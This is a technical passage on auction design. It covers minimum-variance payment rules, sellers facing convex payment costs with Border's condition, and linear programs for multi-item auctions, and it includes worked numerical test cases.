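The division of R among the winners need not be unique. Suppose two items are for sale, bidder 1 has value a or b, bidder 2 has value c or d, all four combinations are equally likely, and both bidders always win. Let bidder 1 pay ε more at (a, c) and (b, d) and ε less at (a, d) and (b, c), while bidder 2 does the opposite. This changes neither the revenue at any profile nor any interim payment. If the original payments are optimal and lie strictly between their bounds, the new payments are also optimal for small ε. Two correct programs can therefore return different payments, so a comparison between them should use R.

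### One item: the winner pays her bid

With a single item and no lotteries, only one winner pays, so the solution is unique and has a closed form. Waehrer and colleagues proved that the winner-pays-bid rule has the least revenue variance when the highest value wins and losers pay nothing. According to Bojko and colleagues, this proof extends to any allocation rule with minimal changes.

The proof looks at one bidder and one value at a time. Given that bidder i has value v_i and wins, revenue equals her payment, because nobody else pays. Her payment averages z_i(v_i)/x_i(v_i) over those profiles, whatever the payment rule, since she pays z_i(v_i) overall and pays only when she wins. Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average, so

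E[g(R) | v_i, i wins] ≥ g(z_i(v_i)/x_i(v_i)).

The winner-pays-bid rule charges bidder i z_i(v_i)/x_i(v_i) every time she wins, so it attains the bound. Summing over bidders and values completes the proof. The proof requires independent values, but the bidders may have different distributions.

The optimality conditions give the same answer. If a winning bidder's payment lies strictly between 0 and her value v_i, revenue must be the same at every profile where she wins with that value. That revenue is her own payment, so λ_i(v_i) = 2b_i(v_i).

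This case is a good first test of a program. For two uniform bidders on the ten-value grid of midpoints, with coin tosses at ties, the winner pays b(v) = v/2. Average revenue is 0.3325 and its second moment is 0.12438, so the solver should return a variance of 0.01382. With continuous values, the variance is 1/72, or about 0.01389.

The program cannot choose a reserve price, because the reserve is part of the allocation rule. Waehrer and colleagues found that in both first-price and second-price auctions, the more risk-averse a seller is, the lower her best reserve. To choose one numerically, the designer has to solve the program for several reserves and weigh average revenue against risk, since both change with the reserve.

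### Why the argument fails for two items

When two bidders win, the revenue at a profile is the sum of their payments. Keeping each bidder's own payment steady is no longer enough to minimize the variance, because revenue also varies less when one winner pays more at the profiles where the other pays less.

Bojko and colleagues study the smallest case, with two identical items and three bidders who each want one and have values uniform on [0,1]. The two highest values win. A bidder with value v loses only if both rivals have higher values, so

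x(v) = 1 − (1 − v)² = 2v − v²,

z(v) = v² − (2/3)v³,

b(v) = z(v)/x(v) = v(3 − 2v)/(3(2 − v)).

Average revenue is three times the average of z, which is 1/2.

A bidder with value 0.5 bids 0.222. If the other winner has value 0.9 and bids 0.327, revenue is 0.549. If the other winner has value 0.6 and bids 0.257, revenue is 0.479. The first bidder's payment is strictly between 0 and 0.5 in both cases, so the two revenues would be equal at an optimum. Charging her less in the first case and more in the second reduces the variance without changing her average payment.

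The second moment is the sum of the average of the squared payments, 0.137, and twice the average product of the two winners' payments, 0.127. The winner-pays-bid rule minimises the first term among ex post IR rules, but with two items the second term is nearly as large.

Bojko and colleagues first reduce the second part by hand. In their rule the highest bidder pays b_1(v_1) and the second-highest pays b_2(v_2), each a function of her own value only. A bidder with value v is highest with probability v² and second with probability 2v(1 − v), so the interim payments come out right if

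v² b_1(v) + 2v(1 − v) b_2(v) = z(v).

The payments with the least revenue variance make b_1 as large as possible. For v up to 0.6, the highest bidder pays her full value and b_2 makes up the rest of z(v). Above 0.6, charging her full value whenever she is highest would make her expected payment exceed z(v), so she pays z(v)/v² = 1 − 2v/3 when she is highest and nothing when she is second. The highest bidder's payment rises to 0.6 at v = 0.6, then falls to 1/3 at v = 1 because higher types are highest more often and so pay less each time.

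This raises the squared payments to 0.211 but cuts the product term to 0.050, and the second moment falls from 0.2643 to 0.2613. The rule is still not optimal. When a bidder with value 0.9 is highest and the runner-up has a value above 0.6, revenue is 0.4. When she is second to a bidder with value 1, revenue is 1/3 and she pays nothing. This violates the second of the three conditions, so some of her payment should move to the profiles where she is second.

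### Solving the two-item example as a quadratic program

Bojko and colleagues could not find the optimal rule analytically, so they computed it. Before discretising, they show that payments need to depend only on the two highest values, v_1 ≥ v_2, and on whether the bidder is first or second. They take any feasible rule and replace each winner's payment by its average over the loser's value and over the bidders' identities. Interim payments do not change, and neither does average revenue given v_1 and v_2. Revenue no longer varies with the loser's value, so by Jensen's inequality the second moment of revenue cannot rise.

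The unknowns are now two functions, P_1(v_1, v_2) and P_2(v_1, v_2). For uniform values, the program is to minimise

∫∫ (P_1 + P_2)² · 6v_2 dv_2 dv_1, over v_1 ≥ v_2,

where 6v_2 is the density of the two highest values, subject to

∫₀^v P_1(v, u) 2u du + 2v ∫_v^1 P_2(u, v) du = z(v), for all v,

0 ≤ P_1 ≤ v_1 and 0 ≤ P_2 ≤ v_2.

The first integral covers the profiles where the bidder has the highest value and the runner-up has value u. The second covers those where she has the second-highest value and the highest bidder has value u. A grid with m values gives m(m + 1) unknowns instead of 3m³, or 2,550 instead of 375,000 when m = 50.

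Ties change the weights on a grid. The highest value is v_a and the second-highest is a lower v_b with probability 3f_a(F_b² − F_(b−1)²), since one of the three bidders has v_a and the maximum of the other two is v_b. The two highest values both equal v_a with probability 3f_a²F_(a−1) + f_a³. These weights sum to 1, which provides a check on the code.

The program's optimum has a second moment of about 0.255. The paper does not state the grid size or give a figure for uniform pricing, where both winners pay the highest losing value. Under that rule, revenue is twice the lowest of three uniform values. The square of the lowest value averages 1/10, so the second moment is 4 × 1/10 = 0.4.

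| Payment rule | E[R²] | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform pricing | 0.400 | 0.150 | 0.39 |
| Winner pays bid | 0.2643 | 0.0143 | 0.12 |
| Hand-built rule | 0.2613 | 0.0113 | 0.11 |
| Quadratic program | 0.255 | 0.005 | 0.07 |

The variances are calculated by subtracting 1/4, the square of the average revenue with continuous values, from the average squared revenue. The large gap between the first two rows fits a general result. Bojko and colleagues prove that with identical bidders, winner-pays-bid never has a higher variance than uniform pricing whenever there are fewer items than bidders. Each winner's bid equals the average uniform price she would pay given that she wins, so charging her the bid removes the variation around that average.

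### How low the variance can go

The 0.255 is not the optimum for continuous values, which is lower. Under ex post IR, revenue can never exceed the winners' combined value v_1 + v_2. If that were the only restriction besides an average revenue of 1/2, the best revenue function would be

R = min(c, v_1 + v_2),

with c chosen to give the right average. The two highest values add up to less than s, for s ≤ 1, with probability s³/4, so the average of this R is c − c⁴/16. Setting it equal to 1/2 gives c = 0.504, and the second moment is c² − c⁵/10 = 0.2508. No ex post IR rule can do better, so the variance is at least 0.0008.

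An explicit rule comes close to this bound. It starts from a payment rule that Bojko and colleagues designed for interim IR, in which the highest bidder pays (2 − v_2)/4 and the second-highest pays v_2/4, so that revenue is always 1/2. The only breach of ex post IR is that the highest bidder sometimes pays more than her value, which happens at 8% of profiles. Cap her payment at her value. Each type below 0.5 now pays too little on average and can make up the difference when she is second. For v ≤ 0.4, the surcharge that restores her interim payment is

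v(3 − 7v)/(12(1 − v)),

which never exceeds 0.035. Between 0.4 and 0.5 the surcharge is (2 − 4v)³/(24v(1 − v)), and above 0.5 it is zero. With the surcharge, the second-highest bidder still pays less than her value. The rule satisfies every constraint of the continuous program, and its second moment is 0.2518, which makes the variance 0.0018.

The true minimum variance for continuous values therefore lies between 0.0008 and 0.0018, well below the 0.005 in the table. The grid probably causes the difference, since an average revenue of 0.504 instead of 0.5 would add 0.004 to the second moment and account for nearly all of it. A variance computed on a grid should therefore use the average revenue on that grid. With grid values at the midpoints of equal cells and the continuous z(v), average revenue here is exactly 1/2 for every m, because the errors in the v² and v³ terms cancel.

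The bounds also imply that the optimal revenue differs from min(0.504, v_1 + v_2) by at most 0.031 in root-mean-square terms, so it stays near 0.5 at almost every profile. It has to drop only where the winners' values add up to less than 0.504, which happens about 3% of the time. Both winners then pay all or nearly all of their values.

Elsewhere the seller has some freedom in how to divide the total payment between the winners. Winners with values 0.9 and 0.5 pay 0.375 and 0.125 under the explicit rule, but 0.327 and 0.222 under winner-pays-bid. Bojko and colleagues likewise describe the key step as raising the highest bidder's payment and lowering the second-highest bidder's.

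### Dropping the bounds

Without the bounds on payments, the first optimality condition would hold for every bidder at every profile: 2R(v) = λ_i(v_i) for all i. With two or more bidders, R could then depend neither on bidder 1's value nor on anyone else's, so revenue would be constant. Esö and Futó (1999), in *Auction design with a risk averse seller*, found a rule that achieves this for any implementable allocation and any independent values. Bojko and colleagues reproduce it:

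P_i(v) = z_i(v_i) + (1/(n − 1)) Σ_(j≠i) [z̄_j − z_j(v_j)],

where z̄_j is the average of z_j(v_j). Each bidder pays her interim payment and also covers an equal share of every rival's deviation from that rival's average. The deviations cancel when the payments are added up, and revenue is always z̄_1 + ... + z̄_n.

With one item and two bidders whose values are uniform, bidder 1 pays v_1²/2 + 1/6 − v_2²/2. If the values are 1 and 0, the winner pays 2/3 and the loser receives 1/3 from the seller. If they are 0.2 and 0.1, the winner pays 0.182, and the loser gets nothing but pays 0.152, which is more than the item is worth to her. The seller always receives 1/3 in total, and the bidders bear all the risk.

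Sundararajan and Yan (2010), in *Robust Mechanisms for Risk-Averse Sellers*, object that a constant-revenue auction of this kind charges losers and violates both ex post and interim IR. The formula above does violate ex post IR, but it satisfies interim IR. The deviations average to zero over the rivals' values, so a bidder with value v_i expects to pay z_i(v_i), the same as in a first-price auction.

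Winner-pays-bid is optimal among ex post IR rules only if the seller cannot pay the losers, so the lower bound matters even if the upper one stays. In the first-price auction with two uniform bidders, a bidder with value 0.2 pays 0.1 when she wins. Suppose she instead pays her full value of 0.2, and the seller gives her 0.1 whenever she loses to a rival with a value above 0.8. Both events have probability 0.2, so her interim payment does not change, and she never makes a loss. Revenue rises from 0.1 to 0.2 when she wins, and falls by 0.1, from more than 0.4, when such a rival beats her. Making this change for bidders with values close to 0.2 lowers the variance.

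## Choosing allocation and payments together when paying has a convex cost

The minimum-variance quadratic program takes the allocation as given and changes only the payments. When the payment cost is convex, the seller has to choose both together, because the amount she can raise depends on how widely she spreads the allocation. Bidders have the utility v·x − c(p) introduced earlier, with c(p) = p² as the running example.

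### Subsidies in exchange for energy

Greenwald and colleagues had in mind a reverse auction in which a government with a fixed budget offers subsidies to power companies in return for renewable energy. Company i receives a share x_i of the budget and delivers p_i units of energy. Its utility is x_i − c(p_i)/v_i, where v_i measures how much energy it can produce per euro, and c is convex because each further unit costs more to produce than the last. Multiplying this utility by v_i gives v_i x_i − c(p_i) and does not change the company's choices. The government wants as much energy as possible, so energy takes the place of revenue.

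In this example the seller can divide the item, and the shares at each profile add up to at most 1. For an indivisible item, x_i is a probability of winning, and the mathematics is the same as long as a bidder's payment does not depend on the outcome of the lottery.

Dividing the item can raise much more revenue than giving it all to one bidder. Suppose c(p) = p² and n bidders all have value 1, which the seller knows. If she gives the whole item to one bidder, she can charge 1. If she gives each bidder 1/n of it, she can charge each √(1/n), for a total of √n. For n > 1, this is more than the item's value, which cannot happen when c(p) = p. Because c is convex, splitting a payment among more bidders lowers their total cost, so the seller can collect more.

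### Why virtual surplus no longer measures revenue

Let C(v) be the average of c(p), the bidder's cost of paying p, over the other bidders' values. C(v) replaces z(v) in the payment identity, so the average of C(v) over v equals the expected virtual surplus, which is the average of φ(v)x(v). When c(p) = p, this is also the expected revenue.

With c(p) = p², a bidder's average felt cost does not determine her average payment. A bidder who always pays 1 has an average felt cost of 1, and so does a bidder who pays 2 a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise, but the second pays only 1/2 on average. The seller's revenue therefore depends on how the payment rule spreads a given felt cost over profiles and values, which virtual surplus does not capture.

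### From m^n payments to m

The spread over profiles has a simple answer. Take any BIC mechanism, and replace bidder i's payments P_i(v_i, w) by the single amount

h_i(v_i) = c⁻¹(E_w[c(P_i(v_i, w))]),

which she pays whatever the others report. Her average felt cost is the same as before for every report she might make, so BIC and interim IR still hold. Because c⁻¹ is concave, Jensen's inequality gives h_i(v_i) ≥ E_w[P_i(v_i, w)], and revenue cannot fall. The seller therefore needs only one payment for each value, or m payments per bidder instead of m^n.

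Bidders pay h_i(v_i) even when they receive nothing, so the optimal auction is a kind of all-pay auction and generally violates ex post IR. Greenwald and colleagues use the all-pay format to design an auction for a seller who knows only that c(p) = p^d for some d ≥ 2. Everyone pays her bid, and the top quarter of bidders share the item equally. If there are enough bidders and the hazard rate f/(1 − F) never decreases, this auction raises at least 1/16 of the optimal revenue for every such d.

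The replacement does not work for DSIC because the payment identity applies separately at each w and fixes every payment. A DSIC program must list every profile.

### Turning an equality into an inequality

On a grid, a seller who wants revenue takes felt costs at the top of the payment band. For c(p) = p² the payments then satisfy

h_k² = v_k x_k − Σ_(j<k) (v_(j+1) − v_j) x_j.

Let C_k denote the right-hand side, which is linear in the allocation. The equality h_k² = C_k is not a convex constraint, because the points (h, C) = (0, 0) and (2, 4) satisfy it but their midpoint (1, 2) does not. Greenwald and colleagues print the constraint in this form, and a solver for convex programs will reject it or treat the problem as non-convex.

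Replacing = by ≤ makes the constraint convex, since the points with h² ≤ C fill the inside of a parabola. The relaxed constraint is the second-order-cone constraint described earlier. If h_k² were below C_k at an optimum, the seller could raise h_k and increase revenue without affecting any other constraint. Every optimum of the relaxed program therefore satisfies the original equality, so the maximum revenue is unchanged.

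The same step works for any increasing convex c, with the constraint c(h_k) ≤ C_k. For c(p) = p⁴, this constraint can be written as two quadratic constraints, h_k² ≤ s_k and s_k² ≤ C_k, where s_k is an additional unknown.

The step depends on h_k appearing nowhere else in the program. If the designer adds a cap h_k ≤ B, the solver may leave h_k² below C_k for high values, so that those types pay too little for what they receive and lower types gain by imitating them. The computed revenue would then exceed what any BIC auction can raise. The designer has to impose the cap on the felt cost, C_k ≤ c(B), or keep the felt costs as separate unknowns with the neighbouring incentive constraints in both directions.

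### Border's condition

The program still has an allocation variable for each bidder and profile, but if the bidders are identical, almost all of these variables can be eliminated. First, the seller can treat identical bidders alike without losing revenue. Averaging any feasible mechanism's interim allocations and felt costs over all relabellings of the bidders preserves the linear constraints, and since the square root is concave, the resulting payments are at least as high on average. One list of interim allocations x_1, ..., x_m therefore describes every bidder.

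The remaining difficulty is to know which lists a real auction can produce. Two identical bidders cannot both win with probability 0.9 at every value. Border's condition states exactly what is possible when x does not decrease:

n Σ_(t≥k) f_t x_t ≤ 1 − F_(k−1)^n, for k = 1, ..., m, with F_0 = 0.

The left-hand side is the expected amount of the item that goes to bidders with values of at least v_k. The right-hand side is the probability that at least one such bidder exists. Every auction satisfies these m inequalities. Border proved in 1991 that, conversely, if a monotone x satisfies them, some allocation rule has x as its interim allocation.

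The complete program for identical bidders is then

maximise n Σ_k f_k h_k

subject to h_k² ≤ v_k x_k − Σ_(j<k) (v_(j+1) − v_j) x_j, for all k,

0 ≤ x_1 ≤ x_2 ≤ ... ≤ x_m,

and Border's condition for all k.

The program has 2m unknowns, where m is the number of grid values. With 50 grid values and 30 bidders, that is 100 unknowns, whereas there are about 10^51 value profiles. The number of bidders now affects only the coefficients.

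Interim IR gives h_k² ≤ v_k x_k, and the shares add up to at most 1 on average, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the revenue of any solution is at most √(n·E[v]). Greenwald and colleagues derive the same bound with a longer proof and also give a version for other exponents.

### Two small tests

A good first test case has two bidders whose values are 0 or 100 with equal probability. Border's condition for the higher value is 2·(1/2)·x_2 ≤ 1 − 1/4, so x_2 is at most 3/4. Bidders with value 0 should get nothing. The felt cost of a bidder with value 100 is then 100·(3/4) = 75, her payment is √75 = 5√3, and expected revenue is 2·(1/2)·5√3 = 5√3 ≈ 8.66.

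Under DSIC, the best allocation is the same. A bidder with value 100 gets the whole item when her rival has value 0 and half of it otherwise. But she now pays √100 = 10 in the first case and √50 ≈ 7.07 in the second. Expected revenue is 5(1 + √2/2) ≈ 8.54. The average of her squared payment is 75 in both auctions, but her payment now varies with her rival's value, so it averages 8.54 instead of 8.66.

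The program above should return 8.66, and the program with profile-by-profile incentive constraints should return 8.54. If the BIC code returns 8.54, it probably ties payments to profiles somewhere. The gap is only 1.5%, so a loose solver tolerance could hide it. Greenwald and colleagues leave open how large the gap can become with more types. If the item were indivisible and losers paid nothing, the seller would earn 7.5, because she could collect at most 10 from the winner and would have a willing buyer three quarters of the time.

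This example misses some errors because bidders with value 0 get nothing. One such error appears in print. Greenwald and colleagues write the grid program in terms of the increments z_k = x_k − x_(k−1), with Border's condition as

Σ_τ z_τ (1 − F_(max{k,τ}−1)) ≤ (1 − F_(k−1)^n)/n.

The sum has to start at τ = 1, as the integral in the paper's continuous version does, but the printed grid version starts it at τ = k. This omits the part of x_k that lower types also receive, which makes the constraint too weak.

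A second test catches this. Each of the two bidders has value 3 with probability 0.8 and value 10 with probability 0.2. In the optimal auction the higher value wins and ties split the item, so x_1 = 0.4 and x_2 = 0.9. The payments are √1.2 ≈ 1.10 and √6.2 ≈ 2.49, and revenue is 2.749. The printed version of the constraint gives revenue of 2.830 with x_2 = 1.22, which is impossible because a share of one item can't exceed 1.

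### What the optimum looks like for uniform values

The spread of felt cost over values is harder than the spread over profiles. A small increase in C_k raises h_k at the rate μ_k = 1/(2h_k). Types who already pay a lot have a low μ_k, so extra felt cost brings in less money from them. Raising x_k slightly raises C_k by v_k per unit but lowers C_j for every higher type, by v_(k+1) − v_k. For c(p) = p², the effect on revenue per unit of probability is therefore

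ψ_k = v_k μ_k − (v_(k+1) − v_k) Σ_(j>k) f_j μ_j / f_k.

If every μ_k is 1, as it is when c(p) = p, this is the grid virtual value φ_k. Here the weights depend on the payments, and these depend on the whole allocation. The seller cannot calculate ψ first and then choose the allocation. But because the program is convex, an allocation is optimal exactly when it maximises the average of ψ_k x_k over all feasible allocations, with ψ calculated from that same allocation. (If some h_k is zero, its μ_k is infinite, and the condition needs a limit.)

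Greenwald and colleagues knew of no closed form for the general problem. For values uniform on [0,1], the condition is simple enough to solve by hand. With n ≥ 4 bidders, the solution is

x(v) = 4v³/n, h(v) = √(3/n)·v².

To check it, substitute h into the continuous version of ψ:

ψ(v) = v μ(v) − ∫_v^1 μ(u) du = (√(n/3)/2)·[1/v − (1/v − 1)] = √(n/3)/2.

This is the same for every v, so always allocating the whole item maximizes the average of ψx over feasible allocations. Border's condition also holds when n is at least 4, because it requires 1 − t⁴ ≤ 1 − t^n for every t between 0 and 1. Revenue is n times the average of h, or √(n/3).

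The seller can implement this interim allocation by drawing four bidders at random and giving the item to the one with the highest value. Bidders report their values before learning who was drawn, and all of them pay √(3/n)·v², whether or not they were drawn. With exactly four bidders, the highest value always wins and there is no reserve price.

Giving the item to the bidder with the highest of all n values raises 2√(n(n − 1))/(n + 2). With 30 bidders this is 1.84, while the optimum is √10 ≈ 3.16. As n grows, the revenue from this rule approaches 2, while the optimum grows without limit.

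With only two bidders, the optimal auction gives the bidder with the higher value the whole item only if her value v is at least a ≈ 0.405. Below that she receives the fraction (v/a)² and the seller keeps the rest. A bidder with value v pays √3·v²/(2a) if v is below a and √(v²/2 + a²/4) if it is above. The constant a is the number that makes ψ equal to 0 at every value below a. Revenue is √(2 + a²)/2 ≈ 0.736.

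| Allocation rule, two uniform bidders | Expected revenue |
|---|---|
| Highest value wins, reserve 1/2 | 0.640 |
| Highest value wins, no reserve | 0.707 |
| Highest value wins, reserve 0.2 | 0.722 |
| Optimum | 0.736 |

A reserve of 1/2 is optimal for c(p) = p, but here it is worse than no reserve. The best reserve, about 0.2, still excludes low types completely, whereas the optimum does not, because a small payment barely reduces the utility of a bidder who would otherwise pay nothing. All four figures use the interim payments. With DSIC payments, the rule without a reserve raises only 0.533, because the winner then pays the square root of her rival's value.

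The figures are higher on a grid because the solver chooses payments at the top of the payment band, which also made revenue too high in the linear case. With ten equally likely midpoints, the program should return 0.782, about 6% above the continuous optimum. The seller should hold back part of the item at the four lowest grid values, 0.05 to 0.35, and give all of it to the winner at higher values.

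### The experiments

In their two papers, Greenwald and colleagues measure how close simpler rules come to the computed optimum. In the one on perceived payments, they ran IBM's CPLEX solver on programs with an allocation variable for every profile and compared the results with heuristics that need no solver.

The best-motivated heuristic gives each bidder a share proportional to the positive part of her virtual value, then averages the shares to get x and applies the payment formula. The proportions come from maximising Σ √(φ_i x_i), a stand-in for revenue, at each profile. This step is not rigorous, because the paper proves that the average payment is at least the average of φx/p but then treats the inequality as if it held at each profile. The payments are still exact for the allocation, so when virtual values never fall as values rise, the heuristic yields a BIC auction whose revenue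 is a lower bound on the optimum.

They used three distributions: the values 3 and 10 from the test above, five equally likely values from 0 to 1, and a binomial distribution on 0 to 4. With up to three bidders, CPLEX was as fast as the heuristic on the BIC problem. With more bidders it was slower, since each new bidder multiplies the number of profiles by two or five. The heuristic came close to the optimal revenue throughout, but results on such small supports are weak evidence about finer grids.

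The heuristic also has to visit every profile, so its running time grows exponentially too. CPLEX easily solved a relaxed program that has a number of unknowns proportional to nm and only requires the shares to add up to at most 1 on average over all profiles. Its optimum is an upper bound, and for uniform values with four or more bidders the bound is exact, because the solution above uses no other limit on the allocation.

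Border's condition made much larger experiments possible. *Simple vs Optimal Mechanisms in Auctions with Convex Payments* (Greenwald and colleagues) uses 50 random distributions on the values 1 to 50, all with a hazard rate that never falls. It computes the optimal BIC revenue for 1 to 30 bidders with c(p) = p², and simulates 10,000 auctions per distribution for each simpler rule. The table gives its results for 30 bidders next to the shares for uniform values on [0,1], calculated from the formula √(n/3), which applies as the number of bidders n grows.

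| Rule | Share of optimum, 30 bidders | Uniform values, many bidders |
|---|---|---|
| Shares proportional to virtual values | 93% | 93% |
| Equal shares above the median | 87% | 87% |
| Shares proportional to values | 85% | 87% |
| Equal shares above a random bidder's value | 70% | 68% |
| Highest value wins, ties share | 44% | tends to 0 |
| One highest bidder wins | 28% | tends to 0 |

For example, with a reserve at the median, about n/2 bidders receive 2/n each. Their felt cost is 1/2 · 2/n = 1/n, so each pays 1/√n and revenue is √n/2, which is 87% of √(n/3). The two columns agree closely, so the experimental figures probably depend little on the details of the random distributions.

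The theoretical guarantees are far below what the rules achieve, at 42% for the median reserve and 7% for the rule that uses a random bidder's value. The random-bidder rule needs no knowledge of the distribution. According to the paper's abstract, its mechanisms achieve at least 80% of the optimum on average. The median reserve's results are consistent with this, but the random-bidder rule reaches only 70% with 30 bidders.

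The 28% figure for the highest-bidder-wins rule overstates the revenue lost to a bad allocation. Average revenue under that rule was 6.9, just below √50 ≈ 7.07, the most that any bidder on this grid would pay for the whole item at a single profile. The simulation therefore seems to have charged only the winner, with DSIC payments, while the optimum uses interim payments. For 30 uniform bidders, the same allocation earns 31% of the optimum with DSIC payments and 58% with interim ones. Sharing the item still raises revenue substantially, but much of the gap comes from the payment rule.

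### Budgets and risk aversion

A convex payment cost can stand in for a budget. If c(p) = p^d and d is large, payments below 1 cost the bidder almost nothing and payments above 1 cost her a great deal, so she behaves roughly as if she had a budget of 1. This suits a power company with a fixed capacity. It is less suited to a bidder with a cash budget B, who also minds spending money within her budget. The cost c(p) = p + (p/B)^d would describe her better. Greenwald and colleagues show that as d grows, the seller should serve nearly everyone. A reserve that excludes only a fraction 1/(d − 1) of bidders gets arbitrarily close to the optimum as d and the number of bidders increase.

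A designer can also model a known budget B directly by setting c(p) = p and requiring z_k ≤ B for each interim payment. If a bidder's payments never exceed B, their average over w doesn't either, so one payment per value is again enough. The problem is then a linear program, with Border's condition on the allocation and incentive constraints between neighbouring values in both directions.

The cost c(p) also expresses a form of risk aversion, since a bidder dislikes variation in what she pays. The usual model instead makes utility a concave function of total wealth, which is v − p for a winner and −p for a loser. *Prior-independent Auctions for Risk-averse Agents* (Fu, Hartline and Hoy, 2018) studies the tractable case of this model in which a bidder's utility equals her gain up to a capacity C and stays flat beyond it. It considers auctions in which losers pay nothing and winners pay at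 most their bids.

Random payments only reduce revenue in the model with c(p), but they help the seller in the model where a bidder's gains above C are worthless to her. Suppose a bidder with value v wins and gains some amount g between 0 and C. The seller can instead charge her v − C with probability g/C, so that she gains C, and v otherwise, so that she gains nothing. Her average utility and the average payment stay the same. But a bidder with a higher value who pretends to have value v would gain more than C when charged v − C. Since the excess is worthless to her, the lottery makes lying less attractive.

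It follows that some optimal auction charges each winner either v or v − C. The unknowns are then two probabilities per value. Revenue and the incentive constraints are linear in these probabilities. For n bidders, Fu and colleagues obtain a linear program whose size grows with the square of the total number of grid values.

The payment identity from the risk-neutral case fails in this program, and the allocation need not be monotone. In one of their examples, with C = 2, a bidder with value 3 wins with probability 5/6 and a bidder with value 4 with probability only 2/3, yet neither gains by misreporting. Adding a monotonicity constraint may therefore exclude the optimum.

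Using risk aversion can raise revenue substantially. Fu and colleagues take one buyer whose value lies between 1 and 1,000 and exceeds p with probability 1/p, so every fixed price in that range gives expected revenue of 1. With C = 1,000, which is large enough that the capacity never binds in a risk-neutral auction, a rule with two prices earns about 1.55.

Another approach is to keep the classical method and bound its loss. In *The Simple Economics of Approximately Optimal Auctions*, Alaei, Fu and colleagues start from the revenue a seller can earn from one bidder as a function of the probability of serving her. They rank bidders by the derivative of this function, their marginal revenue. For risk-neutral bidders with a single value, this gives Myerson's auction. They prove that the method is optimal whenever revenue is linear in the allocation, and loses at most a factor α if revenue stays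 between a linear function and α times that function.

With c(p) = p², revenue is far from linear in the allocation, since halving a bidder's allocation at every value divides the revenue from her by only √2. For a bidder with known value 1 and share 1/n, revenue is √n times what a linear function would give if it had the same revenue for the whole item, so the factor grows with the number of bidders. This matches the first example, in which sharing the item among n identical bidders raised √n instead of 1.

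### Bidders with different distributions

If bidders are not identical, each needs her own list x_(i,1), ..., x_(i,m), and Border's condition becomes much longer. It now has one inequality for every combination of cutoffs k_1, ..., k_n:

Σ_i Σ_(t≥k_i) f_(i,t) x_(i,t) ≤ 1 − F_(1,k_1−1) · ... · F_(n,k_n−1).

Each combination of cutoffs gives one inequality. With five bidders and 50 values each, there are 51^5 combinations, or about 345 million, if a cutoff may also exclude a bidder. A program can start with a few of these inequalities and add others when a solution violates them, but this requires a fast way to find the violations.

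Andreyanov, Krasikov and Suzdaltsev (2026), in *Reduced Forms*, give a one-dimensional test for continuous values and monotone allocations. Let u_i be the probability that bidder i's value is below her cutoff. Lowering the cutoff so that u_i falls slightly raises the left-hand side of the inequality at the rate x_i, and the right-hand side at a rate equal to the product of the other bidders' u_j. These rates are equal where the inequality is closest to failing, so u_i x_i equals the product of all the bidders' u_j and is the same for every bidder. It is therefore enough to check the cutoffs along the single curve where the u_i x_i are equal. According to Andreyanov and colleagues, earlier work had already reduced the test to one dimension for finite lists of values.

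They also solve for the optimal auction when the revenue from a type is a nonlinear function of her own value and winning probability. This covers bidders with a form of risk aversion outside expected-utility theory, and bidders who invest in raising their value before the auction. When revenue is concave in the winning probability, they find that the seller should scale down the allocation of low types and exclude only those whose marginal revenue is negative even at a winning probability of zero. The model with c(p) = p² falls outside this setting, because the payment √C(v) also depends on the winning probabilities of all lower types. The optimum above for two uniform bidders still follows the same pattern, with the winner receiving a fraction (v/a)² of the item when her value is low.

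## Selling several items: the linear program with all incentive constraints

In the programs so far, a bidder's private information was a single number. When several items are for sale, her type is a list of values, one for each item. Values below are additive, so a bundle is worth the sum of the values of its items.

### Lies that neighbouring constraints miss

Suppose a single buyer values each of two items at 1 or 2. She has type (1, 1) with probability 0.45, type (2, 2) with probability 0.45, and each of the mixed types (2, 1) and (1, 2) with probability 0.05. The seller uses the following rule:

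- type (1, 1) gets both items for 2;
- each mixed type gets only the item she values at 2, for 1;
- type (2, 2) gets both items for 3.

The rule raises 2.35 on average, and no type gains by misreporting one of her two values. For example, type (2, 2) has utility 1, and reporting (2, 1) would also give her 2 − 1 = 1. But if she misreports both values, she gets both items for 2 and her utility rises to 2. Adding a constraint that rules out this misreport lowers the optimal revenue to 2.00, which the seller can earn by offering both items together for 2.

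The one-item argument added up the constraints along a chain of small lies. Here the chain from (2, 2) through (2, 1) to (1, 1) gives

u(2, 2) ≥ u(1, 1) + x_1(1, 1) + x_2(2, 1),

where u is the utility from reporting truthfully and x_j the probability of getting item j. The direct constraint has x_2(1, 1) as its last term. With one item, the chance of winning never falls as the value rises, so the chain implies the direct constraint. In the example, x_2 falls from 1 to 0 when the value of item 1 rises. Ruling out such falls would exclude some truthful mechanisms. If a seller offers either item but not both, a buyer whose value for item 1 rises may switch to it from item 2.

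Sometimes the neighbouring constraints are enough to find the optimal revenue. Liu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Optimal Multi-Item Auctions with I.I.D. Values*, prove this for independent values that share a two-point distribution, using only participation constraints and constraints against understating one value. A designer who does not know whether the neighbouring constraints are enough for her distribution has to include the constraints for every pair of types.

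### What remains of the payment identity

*Duality and Optimality of Auctions for Uniform Distributions* (Giannakopoulos and Koutsoupias, 2014) starts from a theorem of Rochet. With the other bidders' reports held fixed, a mechanism is truthful exactly when the bidder's utility u is a convex function of the bidder's values and its slope in the direction of v_j is x_j(v). The payment is then v_1 x_1 + v_2 x_2 − u. As before, the allocation fixes payments up to a constant.

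With one item, every nondecreasing allocation between 0 and 1 is the slope of some convex function, so the designer can optimise over allocations and ignore u. With two items, x_1 and x_2 must be slopes of the same convex function, so where they are smooth, x_1 must change with v_2 at the same rate as x_2 changes with v_1. Choosing the best allocation separately at each type, as virtual values allow with one item, usually violates this condition.

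Giannakopoulos and Koutsoupias therefore keep u as the unknown. For one buyer with two independent values, uniform on [0,1], integration by parts turns expected revenue into

∫₀¹ u(1, t) dt + ∫₀¹ u(t, 1) dt − 3 ∫₀¹∫₀¹ u(s, t) ds dt.

The seller wants u to be large where one of the values is 1 and small everywhere else. But the slope of u in either direction is at most 1, so making u large on those edges requires some utility in the interior.

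### The program and its size

For one buyer, let t and s be types, f(t) the probability of t, and p(t) the payment. The program is

maximise Σ_t f(t) p(t)

subject to Σ_j t_j x_j(t) − p(t) ≥ Σ_j t_j x_j(s) − p(s), for all t and s,

Σ_j t_j x_j(t) − p(t) ≥ 0, for all t,

0 ≤ x_j(t) ≤ 1, for all j and t.

With two items and 20 grid values for each, there are 400 types and 1,200 unknowns. Each type could report any of the 399 others, so there are 159,600 incentive constraints. There would be 1,520 if each type could misreport just one value by one grid step.

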